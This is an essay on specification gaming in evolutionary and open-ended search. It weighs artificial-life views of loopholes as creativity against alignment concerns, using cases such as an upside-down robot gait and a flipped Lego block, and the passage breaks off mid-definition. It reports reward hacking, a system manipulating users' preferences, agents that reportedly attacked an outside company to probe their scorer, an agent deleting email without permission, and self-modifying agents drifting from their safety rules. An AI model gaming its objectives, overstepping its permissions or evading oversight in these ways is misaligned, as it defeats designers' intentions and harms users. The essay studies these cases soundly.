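# Specification gaming as creative discovery in evolutionary and open-ended search

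## What specification gaming is and why some researchers value it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of a task but not what the person who set it wanted. It is common when a computer searches for solutions by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that score well. Researchers disagree about how to regard it, often when looking at the same examples. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, tend to see it as a mistake in how the task was written. But researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other man-made media, tend to see it as inventiveness they would not want to lose.

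In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They gave the robot a large stock of different gaits before any damage, so that if a leg broke, it could test a few and settle on one that still worked. They built the stock in a physics simulator. Each candidate gait was a list of 36 numbers that governed the swing and timing of the joints, and its score was the distance the simulated robot covered in a set direction in five seconds. To get variety, they also recorded the share of time each foot spent on the ground, sorted into five levels from never to always. A measurement used in a search to decide whether two solutions behave differently is called a behaviour descriptor. Six feet at five levels give 15,625 combinations, and the search looked for the fastest gait for each one.

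One of the 15,625 slots has all six feet at zero, meaning that no foot touches the ground. The search filled this slot, though the team had assumed it would stay empty because a robot has to stand on something. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), whose many co-authors include all four members of the robot team, reports that when the researchers played the video, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

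The elbow gait can easily be called a cheat. Foot contact was meant to show how much a gait relies on each leg, which is what matters once a leg is damaged. When the physical robot lost its middle left leg, for instance, some of the gaits that still worked well were stored ones that hardly used that leg. The elbow gait registers as using no legs, but the robot is still supported by its legs, and losing a whole leg would mean losing an elbow too. The zero foot-contact readings also depend on timing, because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still moving out of its starting position.

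It is about as easy to argue that the gait is an invention. It works, at least in the simulator, and nobody on the team blamed it on a bug in the simulated physics. It meets the condition on foot contact exactly as the researchers coded it. For a robot that had lost the lower part of every leg, it might be the only way to move. Clune calls the gait "extraordinarily creative" in Splinter's *Scientists maimed robots — but it was for a good cause*, a press report from the day the work appeared in *Nature*.

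The two accounts of the episode differ on whether the team asked for a footless gait. Splinter describes a separate challenge, in which the team asked for the fastest walk without a foot touching the ground. If that is right, the robot did what the team asked and hardly cheated. Lehman and colleagues describe the slot as a by-product of the grid, and their version is probably more reliable because the robot's makers helped to write it. In that version, nobody had particularly wanted a footless gait or ruled one out, so it is hard to say which intention the gait violated.

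### How an evolutionary search works

The program that found the gait was an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions and selects from it. The idea comes from biology. Lehman and colleagues explain that evolution can happen in any medium with replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three.

The search starts with a population of candidates, usually random ones. Cully and colleagues began with 400 random gaits. The program then copies a candidate and changes the copy at random. Each of a gait's 36 numbers had a 5 per cent chance of getting a new value, so a typical copy differed from its parent in one or two places. The program next scores the copy, in this case by running the new gait in the simulator and measuring the distance. Finally, a selection rule determines which candidates stay in the population and which reproduce.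 Under the most common rule, as in horse breeding, the candidates with the highest scores have the most offspring. Cully and colleagues instead used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which kept a new gait if no existing gait had the same combination of foot contacts, or if it was faster than the one that did. The program then repeats the process from the copying step.

The loop ran 40 million times, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, and left the team with about 13,000 gaits. In a comparison of 20 million trials each, the loop's best gait moved at 0.40 metres per second, while the best gait generated purely at random moved at 0.21.

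The program keeps a gait because of its score and never compares it with the researchers' idea of walking. They assumed that a robot walks with its feet down, but nothing in the code required this. To rule out the alternative, they would have had to think of it first.

Some searches have no target. In open-ended search, which researchers hope will keep producing new and interesting results indefinitely, digital organisms may simply compete for memory or processor time. In recent systems, a language model trained on text and code changes the candidates, which are usually computer programs, in place of random mutation.

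### The objective and the intended goal

An objective is the quantity that a search is designed to increase. Researchers in evolutionary computation usually call it a fitness function, while those in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, call it reward. The intended goal is what the designer wants, and the objective states only part of it. For example, Cully and colleagues wanted a robot that keeps going when something breaks, but their objective was the distance covered in five seconds. An objective is a proxy when it stands in for a goal that is too hard to measure directly.

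An evaluator, which may be a program, a person, an instrument or another trained model, does the scoring, and it can have faults of its own. Outside the simulator, the team measured the robot's distance with a depth camera on top of the robot and software that tracked its movement from the images. On 40 gaits that the team also measured by hand, the software's median reading was only 2.2 per cent too low. But when damage made the robot flip over, the reading could be several metres out in either direction. The team set every distance below zero or above two metres to zero, so that the algorithm would treat such behaviour as poor. A robot that tried the elbow gait on the laboratory floor would presumably have run into the same rule. If so, the posture that had filled an "impossible" slot in the simulator would have scored zero on the real robot, mainly because of the camera's errors rather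 than how well the robot walked.

This is part of the appeal of exact verifiers, which, if implemented correctly, accept a candidate only if it has the stated property. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs is an exact verifier, but no such program exists for "keeps going when something breaks".

Even a perfectly accurate evaluator can score the wrong thing. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent (a program that acts in an environment) whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent collected the reward by turning the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, and never performed the fairly difficult manoeuvre of picking it up and placing it on the blue one. A fuller specification would also have required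 the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but a bug in the simulator let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead. The designer had made a false assumption about the simulated physics, probably without recognising it as an assumption.

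Specification gaming is also called reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, a recent collection of first-hand accounts, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide it into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has too few constraints. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment specify a task together. The division is still useful for fixing the problem, because a flawed reward needs rewriting, while an environment with too few constraints needs a bug fix or an explicit rule that everyone had thought too obvious to state.

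### Two views of a loophole

Krakovna and colleagues judge the flipped block differently depending on the goal. Researchers who develop learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given. They use Atari video games as tests, and it doesn't matter to them whether a solution exploits a loophole. Exploiting one can even be a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve exactly the specified objective. For someone who needs the blocks stacked, the flipped block is a failure, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the specification rather than the algorithm.

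The first verdict seems a bit generous. The post itself says that stacking is hard, and flipping the block avoided the hard part. The flip therefore shows that the agent can find reward, but not whether it could have stacked. Lehman and colleagues note more generally that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the outcome the researcher had in mind. Some loopholes must therefore reveal more ingenuity than others. The flipped block reveals rather little, but the elbow gait reveals more because a robot on its back still has to coordinate its limbs well enough to move.

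The second verdict matters more as algorithms improve, because better search makes a careless objective more harmful. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that exploits a slight error in the specification. A poorer algorithm would miss that solution and so end up closer to what the designer wanted.

The post also places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped block to Move 37, with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts. Solutions differ along the spectrum in how correct the specification was, and the post acknowledges having no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. Placing a solution on the spectrum requires knowing whether the specification was right, but people often learn that a specification was wrong when a search produces a solution they dislike. This makes the judgment circular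 in the case of the six-legged robot. People who like the elbow gait will say that foot contact was a good measure, while those who dislike it will say that the team should have measured the use of the whole leg.

Artificial-life researchers approach specification gaming from biology, where there is no designer whose wishes matter. Lehman and colleagues use a standard definition of creativity, which requires an invention to be both original and effective, and argue that natural evolution meets it. On one leading theory, feathers first helped dinosaurs regulate their temperature and only later served for flight, yet nobody would call flight a misuse of feathers. A digital search can likewise be admired for using its materials in a way its programmers had not foreseen. Lehman and colleagues compare such a search to a lawyer who finds a subtle loophole, for which people do give credit, and they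 regret that researchers so often treat these results as a nuisance to patch and forget. But unlike natural evolution, a fitness function is someone's attempt to ask for something, so "effective" can mean effective at raising the score or at doing what that person wanted. Lehman and colleagues recognize this and distinguish misspecified fitness functions from what they call "legitimate solutions", among which they count the elbow gait. They also advise anyone who applies such a search to look for ways it could exploit an innocent-looking design decision.

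An exploit is an unexpected solution that scores highly because of a flaw in the objective, the evaluator or the environment. A discovery is an unexpected solution that, when checked independently, still serves the intended goal or another goal that people endorse. One solution can fit both descriptions. Dharna and colleagues report on a controller that learned to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new, but asked the team not to use it again because the mechanical strain might eventually break the machine. The score was accurate, since the plasma was stable, but the objective had left out the wear on the reactor. It is unclear what separates an exploit from a discovery in such a case, and whether the people who wrote the objective or the people who own the reactor should decide.

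## The arguments for welcoming surprise and for controlling it

The fusion team quickly took the auxiliary coils away from the controller and retrained it. Dharna and colleagues report that the new controller also kept the plasma stable, without straining the reactor. People who value surprise can point out that no engineer would have tried those coils, so it took an unconstrained search to show that they work. Those who worry about surprise can reply that the team put a real reactor under strain because nobody had thought to rule the method out. Both sides also have general arguments, which conflict less than they first seem to.

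### The case for surprise

People often cannot tell in advance which ideas will matter. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of deep neural networks, whose potential was unclear to AI researchers for many years. The field coped by letting many schools of thought develop side by side. If a search program is ever to do this kind of research itself, they argue, it will need the same breadth. The argument runs roughly as follows:

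1. Some of the results that people most want from a search are ones they cannot describe beforehand.
2. A search that never departs from its designers' expectations can return only what they could have described.
3. So a search for such results must be free to depart from expectations.

The conclusion follows, but it is weak. It establishes that a certain kind of discovery requires surprise, but not how many surprises are discoveries, so a search that is free in this sense could still return only loopholes.

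The first premise also covers two kinds of ignorance. Sometimes people know what they want but not how to get it. The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo's designers could leave the goal fixed and still be surprised by Move 37. In other cases people do not know what to ask for, and these cases interest open-endedness researchers most. Stanley and Lehman argue that for ambitious problems a fixed objective leads the search astray. This second kind of ignorance justifies giving the search its freedom, but it also makes the results harder to judge, because someone who could not have described a result beforehand may also have trouble recognizing it afterwards.

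### The case for control

The alignment argument begins with the gap between the objective and the intended goal:

1. An objective leaves out part of what its designer wants.
2. Optimization responds to the objective alone, so it does not distinguish an insight from a loophole.
3. A stronger search finds solutions, including harmful ones, that a weaker search would miss.
4. The damage a harmful solution can do grows with what the system is able to affect.
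5. So the stronger a system and the wider its reach, the more people need to control which of its unexpected solutions take effect.

Krakovna and colleagues add a reason why a system's reach matters. Designers usually assume that the system cannot alter its own task specification. This holds in a sealed simulator, but in the real world the specification is stored on a computer or in somebody's head, where the system may be able to change it. They imagine a system that gives drivers directions and scores well when its users are satisfied. It could raise its score by giving good directions, or by changing what users want, nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

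The premise that optimization does not distinguish an insight from a loophole accurately describes selection by score. It is less obviously true of a language model, which has learned a good deal about what people usually mean. Dharna and colleagues considered the hope that this knowledge would curb specification gaming, and concluded from their cases that it has not. A collection of striking cases can show that specification gaming persists, but not whether it has become rarer.

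The premise about stronger search also needs qualifying. A stronger search finds more loopholes, but it also finds more genuine solutions, and it settles on whichever scores higher. An agent that flips a block because stacking is too hard might stack it once it has the skill, if stacking scores higher. Greater capability therefore does not by itself make gaming more common, but it does make a careless objective more harmful, which is enough for the argument.

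The two conclusions are compatible because a search can be free to produce surprising results while people control which of them take effect. They conflict only if people cannot control the effects without also narrowing the search.

### Three levels of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues think that this conflict may be real, and that it is worse in open-ended search than in ordinary optimization. They distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, including an unstated wish that nobody comes to harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards, which in an ordinary search is simply the objective. The third level, agent incentives, appears when the search produces agents that can themselves learn, and consists of the things those agents come to pursue on their own. Hunger in an evolved animal is an example. The elbow gait has no agent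 incentives, since a gait is only a list of numbers.

A mismatch can arise at either step. If the explicit incentives differ from the ideal objective, the result is the familiar kind of specification gaming. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again. If the agent incentives differ from the explicit ones, the problem may appear only when the environment changes. Hunger, for example, helped human ancestors survive when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

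In ordinary optimization the first gap is usually small, because the designer tries to translate the goal directly, for example by rewarding accuracy to get an accurate classifier. In open-ended search the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. An experimenter who hopes for intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this experimenter to the regulator of an economy or an agency that allocates research funds, and they expect such indirect influence to be harder to control.

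This also makes the idea of a loophole harder to apply. A digital organism that survives in a bizarre way has not cheated, because the rules required only survival. The experimenter can only ask whether it serves the ideal objective, which they may never have written down.

### What biological evolution is supposed to show

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the gaps between levels can be a good thing. They consider biological evolution as if it were a search for beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet evolution produced intelligent humans. Human desires then diverged from reproduction, and people now use birth control. Reason was first useful for survival, but it also let people question where their desires came from and build institutions with other aims. Ecoffet and colleagues say that a society bent on maximizing reproduction would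 eliminate things such as love, justice, creativity and serious intellectual work as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans went beyond what evolution rewarded.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search may produce agents that outgrow their incentives, that this may sometimes be desirable, and that the approach may therefore be fundamentally at odds with control from above. Alignment research, by contrast, usually aims to keep an agent's incentives close to what its designers want. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's capability and its goals can vary independently, underlies that aim. If the thesis is right, a very intelligent machine could take over the planet's resources to make paperclips while fully understanding how trivial that goal is. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that such a machine seems possible.

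The analogy seems to prove less than it is meant to. Evolution had no goal, so Ecoffet and colleagues supplied one that humans satisfy. If they had imagined a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, contraception would be a textbook case of specification gaming. The people who judge the outcome to be good are also its products, and an evolved paperclip maker could presumably be just as satisfied with its own history.

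Another difficulty is that humans are the agents that broke free in the evolutionary story, but with AI they would be the designers, in the place of the process that the agents left behind. Whether this ends well for humans depends on what the agents come to care about. To address this question, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying how human morality arose and how inevitable it was. They also note that moral realism, the view that ethical truths are objective, would make evolved agents more likely to reason their way to the same moral conclusions as people. But moral realism is disputed, which makes it a risky basis for safety.

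The biological record on control is also mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape the products of an open-ended process after the fact. But an attempt to raise honey production produced "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia wrecked ecosystems without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Nobody knows whether a second run of evolution would produce anything like humans. Ecoffet and colleagues propose asking the same question of artificial systems by running a search for a while, copying it, and seeing how much the copies diverge. If the broad outcomes are similar, control becomes more plausible even when the details remain unpredictable.

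### A free research society and a directed one

Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two imagined societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists follow whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and limits what they may tell one another. These restrictions seem likely to slow progress badly. The free society would probably advance faster, but it would also publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. They use the comparison to show that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation with the most benefit and the least risk.

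The comparison is not a very strong argument that creativity and control must conflict, because it varies two things at once. The agency restricts both what scientists investigate and what they release. A society could restrict only what they release, and real societies sometimes do. Ecoffet and colleagues mention security researchers, who try to disclose software vulnerabilities responsibly, and biodefence researchers, who have to decide what to keep secret. Ecoffet and colleagues are unsure whether lessons from these fields carry over to computer search.

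Researchers could likewise let a search program explore freely and check its results carefully before running anything outside the laboratory. This works only if the exploration is harmless. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent research group METR, reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at the AI company OpenAI attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how their scorer worked. If candidates can act on the world during the search, a check before release comes too late, and the exploration itself needs some control.

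### Whether safety has to come first

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for caution in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from, and they focus mainly on agents built on language models. They argue that open-ended AI "trades control for creativity" and give two reasons. Such a system usually has no fixed objective that could be used to steer it, and guidance that worked earlier may stop working because both the agent and its surroundings keep changing.

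It is not entirely clear how much caution they want. The subtitle concerns deployment, but in the text they argue that people must address the risks "before further development". In a later reply to critics, they deny that they want development broadly constrained. The weakest version is easy to accept, but the strongest would stop a good deal of research, so much of the disagreement depends on which one they mean.

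Sheth and colleagues base their argument from unpredictability on their definition of open-endedness. If a system keeps producing novelty, an observer who stops learning today will find some later products harder to predict, so they argue that nobody can be confident now that those products will be safe. But a product can be hard to predict and still be harmless. Experts could not foresee Move 37, though they could reasonably expect AlphaGo to play moves that helped it win. Sheth and colleagues answer that a fixed reward gives people some basis for prediction and an open-ended system gives them none. That is a fair answer, but their definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. The definition therefore supports a warning against certifying a system once and then no longer monitoring it.

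Some of their evidence concerns OpenClaw, an agent that people can extend with add-on skills. It deleted a user's email after its working memory filled up and a routine for condensing that memory discarded an earlier instruction to ask before acting. This shows guidance failing over a long run, but it has little to do with creativity, since the agent had not found a clever new solution.

Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that speed, novelty and safety form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Those figures are consistent with a product that grew faster than its security, but they don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a more careful team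 might have kept the same pace with fewer vulnerabilities. A badly run system can presumably improve all three at once, so the trade-off could only apply to systems that are already about as good as they can be.

Sheth and colleagues themselves take up three objections:

- Groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour without being told to. They reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in a freer one, and that a group can also amplify a failure.
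- Open-ended methods may make AI more robust. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, makes this case at length, on the grounds that agents trained on a continual supply of varied challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and partners. Sheth and colleagues accept the benefit but answer that the same adaptability can produce failures nobody tested for.
- Safety measures may prove ineffective, or so restrictive that they destroy what makes open-ended systems useful. They reply that early analysis can prevent both accidents and a later overreaction by regulators.

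The second reply is the most convincing, since coping with a new task and respecting a limit are different abilities. The third is more of a hope, because it assumes the analysis will find measures that work.

Other researchers object to the order that the word "precede" implies. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a conceptual paper on open-ended AI, holds that work on capability and work on safety must proceed "together, not in sequence", though it agrees that what makes a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. That seems right in practice, since it is hard to test protections for a kind of system nobody has built. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes a program that evolves coding agents, expresses confidence that the work was never unsafe but concedes that scaled-up versions could be. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents that modify themselves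 can drift from their original safety principles.

Whether control reduces creativity is partly an empirical question, and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it. The researchers had language models repeatedly revise small programs that must check for permission before they act. Most of the revisions were meant to make the programs cheaper to run. One saved money by remembering an earlier permission and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. It passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without changing that number. The original program still behaved correctly because it checked every time, but the revised one kept acting after its permission had been withdrawn.

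Zhang and colleagues then varied which programs had to pass the new tests. In one condition, they rechecked only the program that the language model would revise next, and 22 of 72 lines of revision ended with an unsafe program in use. In another, they rechecked only the program that was about to run. None of the 72 lines ended with an unsafe program in use when judged by the original tests, and two did when judged by a separate set that combined events in new ways. The language model had still started a revision from an unsafe program 46 times along the way. So in this setting, they could leave the search fairly free and control what ran.

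In a related experiment with full checking, every program was correct at the end and running costs still fell by over 43 per cent on average, not counting the cost of the checking. The revisions aimed at efficiency or clearer code rather than novelty, and the researchers could state exactly what counted as a violation. The result is evidence against the idea that safety always removes most of the benefit, but it does not show how much creativity would survive where people have no exact test for violations.

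### Exceeding expectations without escaping intentions

Dharna and colleagues come from both camps, among them Lehman and Clune on one side and Krakovna on the other. In their conclusion, they doubt that better objectives will be enough. An automated safeguard is itself a proxy, so it can game its own objective, or the model it supervises can game it. They also doubt that strict adherence to any objective leaves enough room for discovery. They describe the challenge as building systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions".

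The phrase distinguishes an expectation, which is a prediction about what the search will return, from an intention, which is a view about what the search is for. People easily confuse the two. Eliminating surprise would protect expectations at the expense of discovery, while trusting every high score would ignore intentions. The distinction works well where people can state their intention independently, as in Go. It also works for the fusion reactor, though with some delay, because any of the physicists would have ruled out the strain if asked.

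It works much less well when nobody had a specific intention to consult, as with the elbow gait. People may start an open-ended search with little more than a hope of finding something interesting, which rules out almost nothing. It is also unclear whether a system must respect what people want at the start or what they come to endorse later. The argument from evolution depends on the second reading, but a safety engineer will usually need the first. Dharna and colleagues add that people disagree about values and change their minds, and suggest asking the public regularly, for instance by voting. That is a reasonable way to decide whose intentions count, but it is slow compared with a search that can test millions of candidates.

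So the formula mainly restates the problem, though better than either side's slogan does. It describes what success would look like but gives no way to find out whether a particular surprise has escaped anyone's intentions, and Dharna and colleagues present it as a challenge rather than an answer. Their own collection shows how much is left to judgment. One evolved circuit was supposed to generate a steady signal but instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers. They describe this as cheating in one chapter, and in the closing discussion they list the circuit among the surprising artefacts that suggest AI will go on expanding human understanding. Both descriptions are fair, because the circuit failed as a signal generator and taught its makers something about hardware.

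## What creativity theory says about loopholes

The evolved circuit that picked up radio waves did badly by one measure and well by another. Creativity theory is directly relevant to such cases because its most widely used definition of creativity depends on a measure that somebody else has to supply.

Under the standard definition in psychology, a creative product is both original and effective. Originality alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the product only has to be new to its maker. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first, because Newton did not copy it. By that standard, a search program that finds a trick engineers have known for years may still have done something creative.

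### Effective for whom

Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that both halves of the definition are relative. A product is original relative to a context, such as one creature's experience or the whole history of art, and effective relative to a norm, meaning someone's goals or values. He gives two examples that count as creative in different senses. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, made a tool to reach food, though she had never made one like it or seen another crow do so. Her tool was new to her and effective for her own purpose. People call Van Gogh creative by comparing him with other artists and applying the values of today's critics.

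The same analysis applies to the agent that flipped the red block instead of stacking it. The flip was presumably new to the agent, and it was effective by the reward's norm but not by the designer's. These judgments don't contradict each other because they use different norms. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that the definition is widely accepted but has been hard to quantify, which is unsurprising if effectiveness depends on who judges it.

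Philosophers have met a version of this problem in immoral creativity, such as creative accounting that cheats investors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to keep effectiveness in the definition of creativity without praising fraud. Paisley Livingston requires only that the product be an effective means to its intended end, whatever the end is worth. Berys Gaut requires that it be good of its kind, so a scheme can be a good swindle without being a good thing. Both proposals work for a crooked accountant, who knows what he is trying to do, but they work less well for the flipped block, which is useless for the designer's intended end and excellent for collecting reward. Someone still has to choose the end or kind by which to judge it.

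Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that something can be creative without being valuable. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to be useful even for torture, and argue that it may still be creative if it is new and its maker produced it in the right way. If they are right, calling a loophole creative does not imply that it is valuable. An alignment researcher could agree that a search was creative and still want to get rid of the result.

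### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher whose work shaped the study of creativity in computers, adds surprise to the definition and distinguishes three ways of producing it. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, such as a horse and wings to make Pegasus. Exploratory creativity finds something new within a "conceptual space", a set of elements with rules for combining them. Dickens did this when he described Scrooge with an unexpectedly long string of adjectives, which English grammar had always allowed. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. Chemists had assumed that the atoms in a molecule form open chains, and Kekulé dropped the assumption when he proposed that benzene is a ring.

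Boden thinks transformation is generally the most significant kind of creativity, because its results were impossible under the old rules. A loophole often looks transformational because it also seemed impossible, but it may only have broken a rule that the observer had in mind. For example, a gait with no foot contact seemed impossible until the search found one. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as a departure from expectations and stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. A solution that the rules always allowed can therefore surprise people as much as one that breaks them.

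### Wiggins's framework

Boden never says exactly what the rules of a conceptual space are. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tries to make her account precise, mainly by separating rules that she ran together. His system has these parts:

- U, the universe, contains every possible concept, complete or partial, including an empty concept from which a search can begin.
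- R is the set of rules that bound the accepted space. In a field where many people work, R records what they agree counts as, say, a Bach chorale.
- T is the traversal strategy, the way a particular creator gets from existing concepts to new ones. An expert organist and a struggling student may share the same R for chorales but have very different Ts.
- E is the set of evaluation rules, which pick out the concepts that have value.

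He also needs a language in which to write the rules and two procedures for applying them. One procedure gives every concept a number between 0 and 1 under a set of rules, and a concept passes if it gets at least 0.5. The other takes an ordered list of concepts and applies T to produce the next list, consulting R and E if T requires it. Repeating this from the empty concept yields everything the creator can reach. If D stands for that set, and R(U) for the concepts in U that pass R, the framework in slightly simplified notation is:

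- C = R(U), the accepted space;
- B = D \ C, the concepts that the creator reaches outside the accepted space;
- V = E(B), the members of B that have value.

D need not lie inside C. A creator's technique may fail to reach parts of the accepted space, and may also take the creator outside it. Wiggins uses the term uninspiration for cases where the creator finds nothing valuable, which can happen even when the accepted space contains many valuable things. This may have happened to the block-flipping agent, since good stacks existed and it did not find them.

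If B is not empty, Wiggins calls the result aberration. He chose the negative word to reflect the hostility that changes of style often meet in the art world. Aberration is perfect if everything in B has value (V = B), productive if only some of it does, and pointless if none of it does. For perfect aberration, he suggests widening R to admit the new concepts. For productive aberration, he suggests widening R just enough to admit the valuable concepts and adjusting T to avoid the rest. For pointless aberration, he suggests adjusting T and leaving R alone.

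The framework also weakens Boden's ranking of transformation above exploration. Changing R means searching through possible sets of rules instead of possible products, so transformation is exploration at a higher level. Exploration under an unchanged R might also find something extremely rare and valuable, while a change to R might admit only one extra concept of little interest.

### The upside-down robot, judged twice

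Suppose first that R contains only the robot team's program requirement, that a gait be a list of 36 numbers the simulator could run. T is the loop of copying, random change and selection, and E prefers the faster of two gaits with the same foot contacts. The elbow gait then lies inside the accepted space, and it has value under E because it was the fastest gait found for its slot. Under these assumptions, finding it is exploratory creativity, like Dickens's adjectives, and involves no aberration.

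That verdict follows too easily. If the rules are whatever the program enforces, a search can never leave the accepted space, and B is always empty. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground was then exploring too, as was the agent that flipped the block, so the theory no longer distinguishes specification gaming from other exploration.

Suppose R also includes the team's assumption that a walking robot has its feet on the ground. The same search still finds the same gait, but the gait now falls in B, and its status depends on E. If E still rewards speed, and the elbow gait is the only gait in B, the aberration is perfect and the team should stop requiring feet on the ground. If E instead measures whether the gait would help a robot that has lost a whole leg, the gait probably fails, because the robot would have lost an elbow as well. The aberration is then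 pointless, and the team should change the search so that it no longer produces such gaits. If the search had found several upside-down gaits and only some of them helped, the aberration would have been productive.

The team never required the robots to stand on their feet, though that rule could reasonably be included in R, since Wiggins treats R as a shared understanding and everyone in the laboratory would probably have agreed with it. The rule is an expectation about gaits, and the purpose of the gaits belongs in E.

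Wiggins insists on keeping E independent of R, and his reading of Kekulé shows why. Chemists judged the benzene ring by whether it explained the chemical data. If they had also marked it down for not being a chain, they could not have accepted it. Similarly, a team that deducted points for every raised foot would be unlikely to learn that a robot can walk without using its feet.

The framework is weaker at handling a fault in E itself, the problem that worries alignment researchers most. Wiggins sets aside how to assess value and says acceptability depends on "whatever audience" the creator is playing to. A search with a flawed objective has in effect two audiences, the program that scores the candidates and the people who want to use them. An exploit is a candidate that satisfies the program's E but not the people's. Adjusting T, his remedy for pointless aberration, may block one loophole,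 but the search will keep looking for others as long as the program's E rewards them.

### Measuring how many surprises are good

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, asks what evidence would show that a program had behaved creatively on a given occasion. People rate each product from 0 to 1 for typicality (how far it is an example of the intended kind) and quality (how good an example it is). He also takes account of the "inspiring set", the known examples that guided the program's design.

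From these ingredients Ritchie builds 18 criteria, most of them averages or proportions. Some test basic competence, such as whether a joke generator's output consists of recognizable jokes, or whether a program can reproduce the examples that inspired it. Others measure how much of the typical output is good, which he calls conventional skill. Unconventional skill means producing untypical things that people still rate highly, and the most demanding criterion also requires them to be outside the inspiring set. Ritchie offers the criteria as a set to choose from, and says that researchers who used them as a checklist misunderstood him.

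One criterion measures the share of untypical products that are good, which is close to the number missing from the general argument for surprise. Ritchie reports figures from a study of WASP, a program that wrote four-line stanzas in the metre of a sixteenth-century Spanish sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 results. With the threshold at 0.7 for both typicality and quality, 12 per cent of the untypical results were good. With the same poems, lowering only the quality threshold to 0.3 raised the share to 45 per cent, and setting both thresholds at 0.5 reduced it to zero. Ritchie suggests that ratings of human work could help to set the thresholds, but admits that choosing them is far from trivial.

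Another of Ritchie's cases is closer to specification gaming. Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", searches for blends that fit a stated goal. Its developers measured quality by how well each blend met the goal, which the program was already trying to maximize, rather than by asking people to rate the blends. In one of three domains, the invention of new creatures, every product got full marks, so all the untypical ones counted as good. Ritchie does not say that the developers were wrong to measure this, but he complains that they changed the meaning of the criteria while keeping the formulas. With that change, the criteria could not distinguish exploits from unconventional skill, because an exploit scores well on the objective by definition.

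### Novel and learnable

Ritchie's criteria describe a finished batch of products, whereas open-endedness concerns whether a system can keep producing new ones. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it from the point of view of an observer who watches the products appear one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the products up to time t. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

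- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the observer stops learning at any point, something even harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Having seen more of the past always helps the observer to predict what follows.

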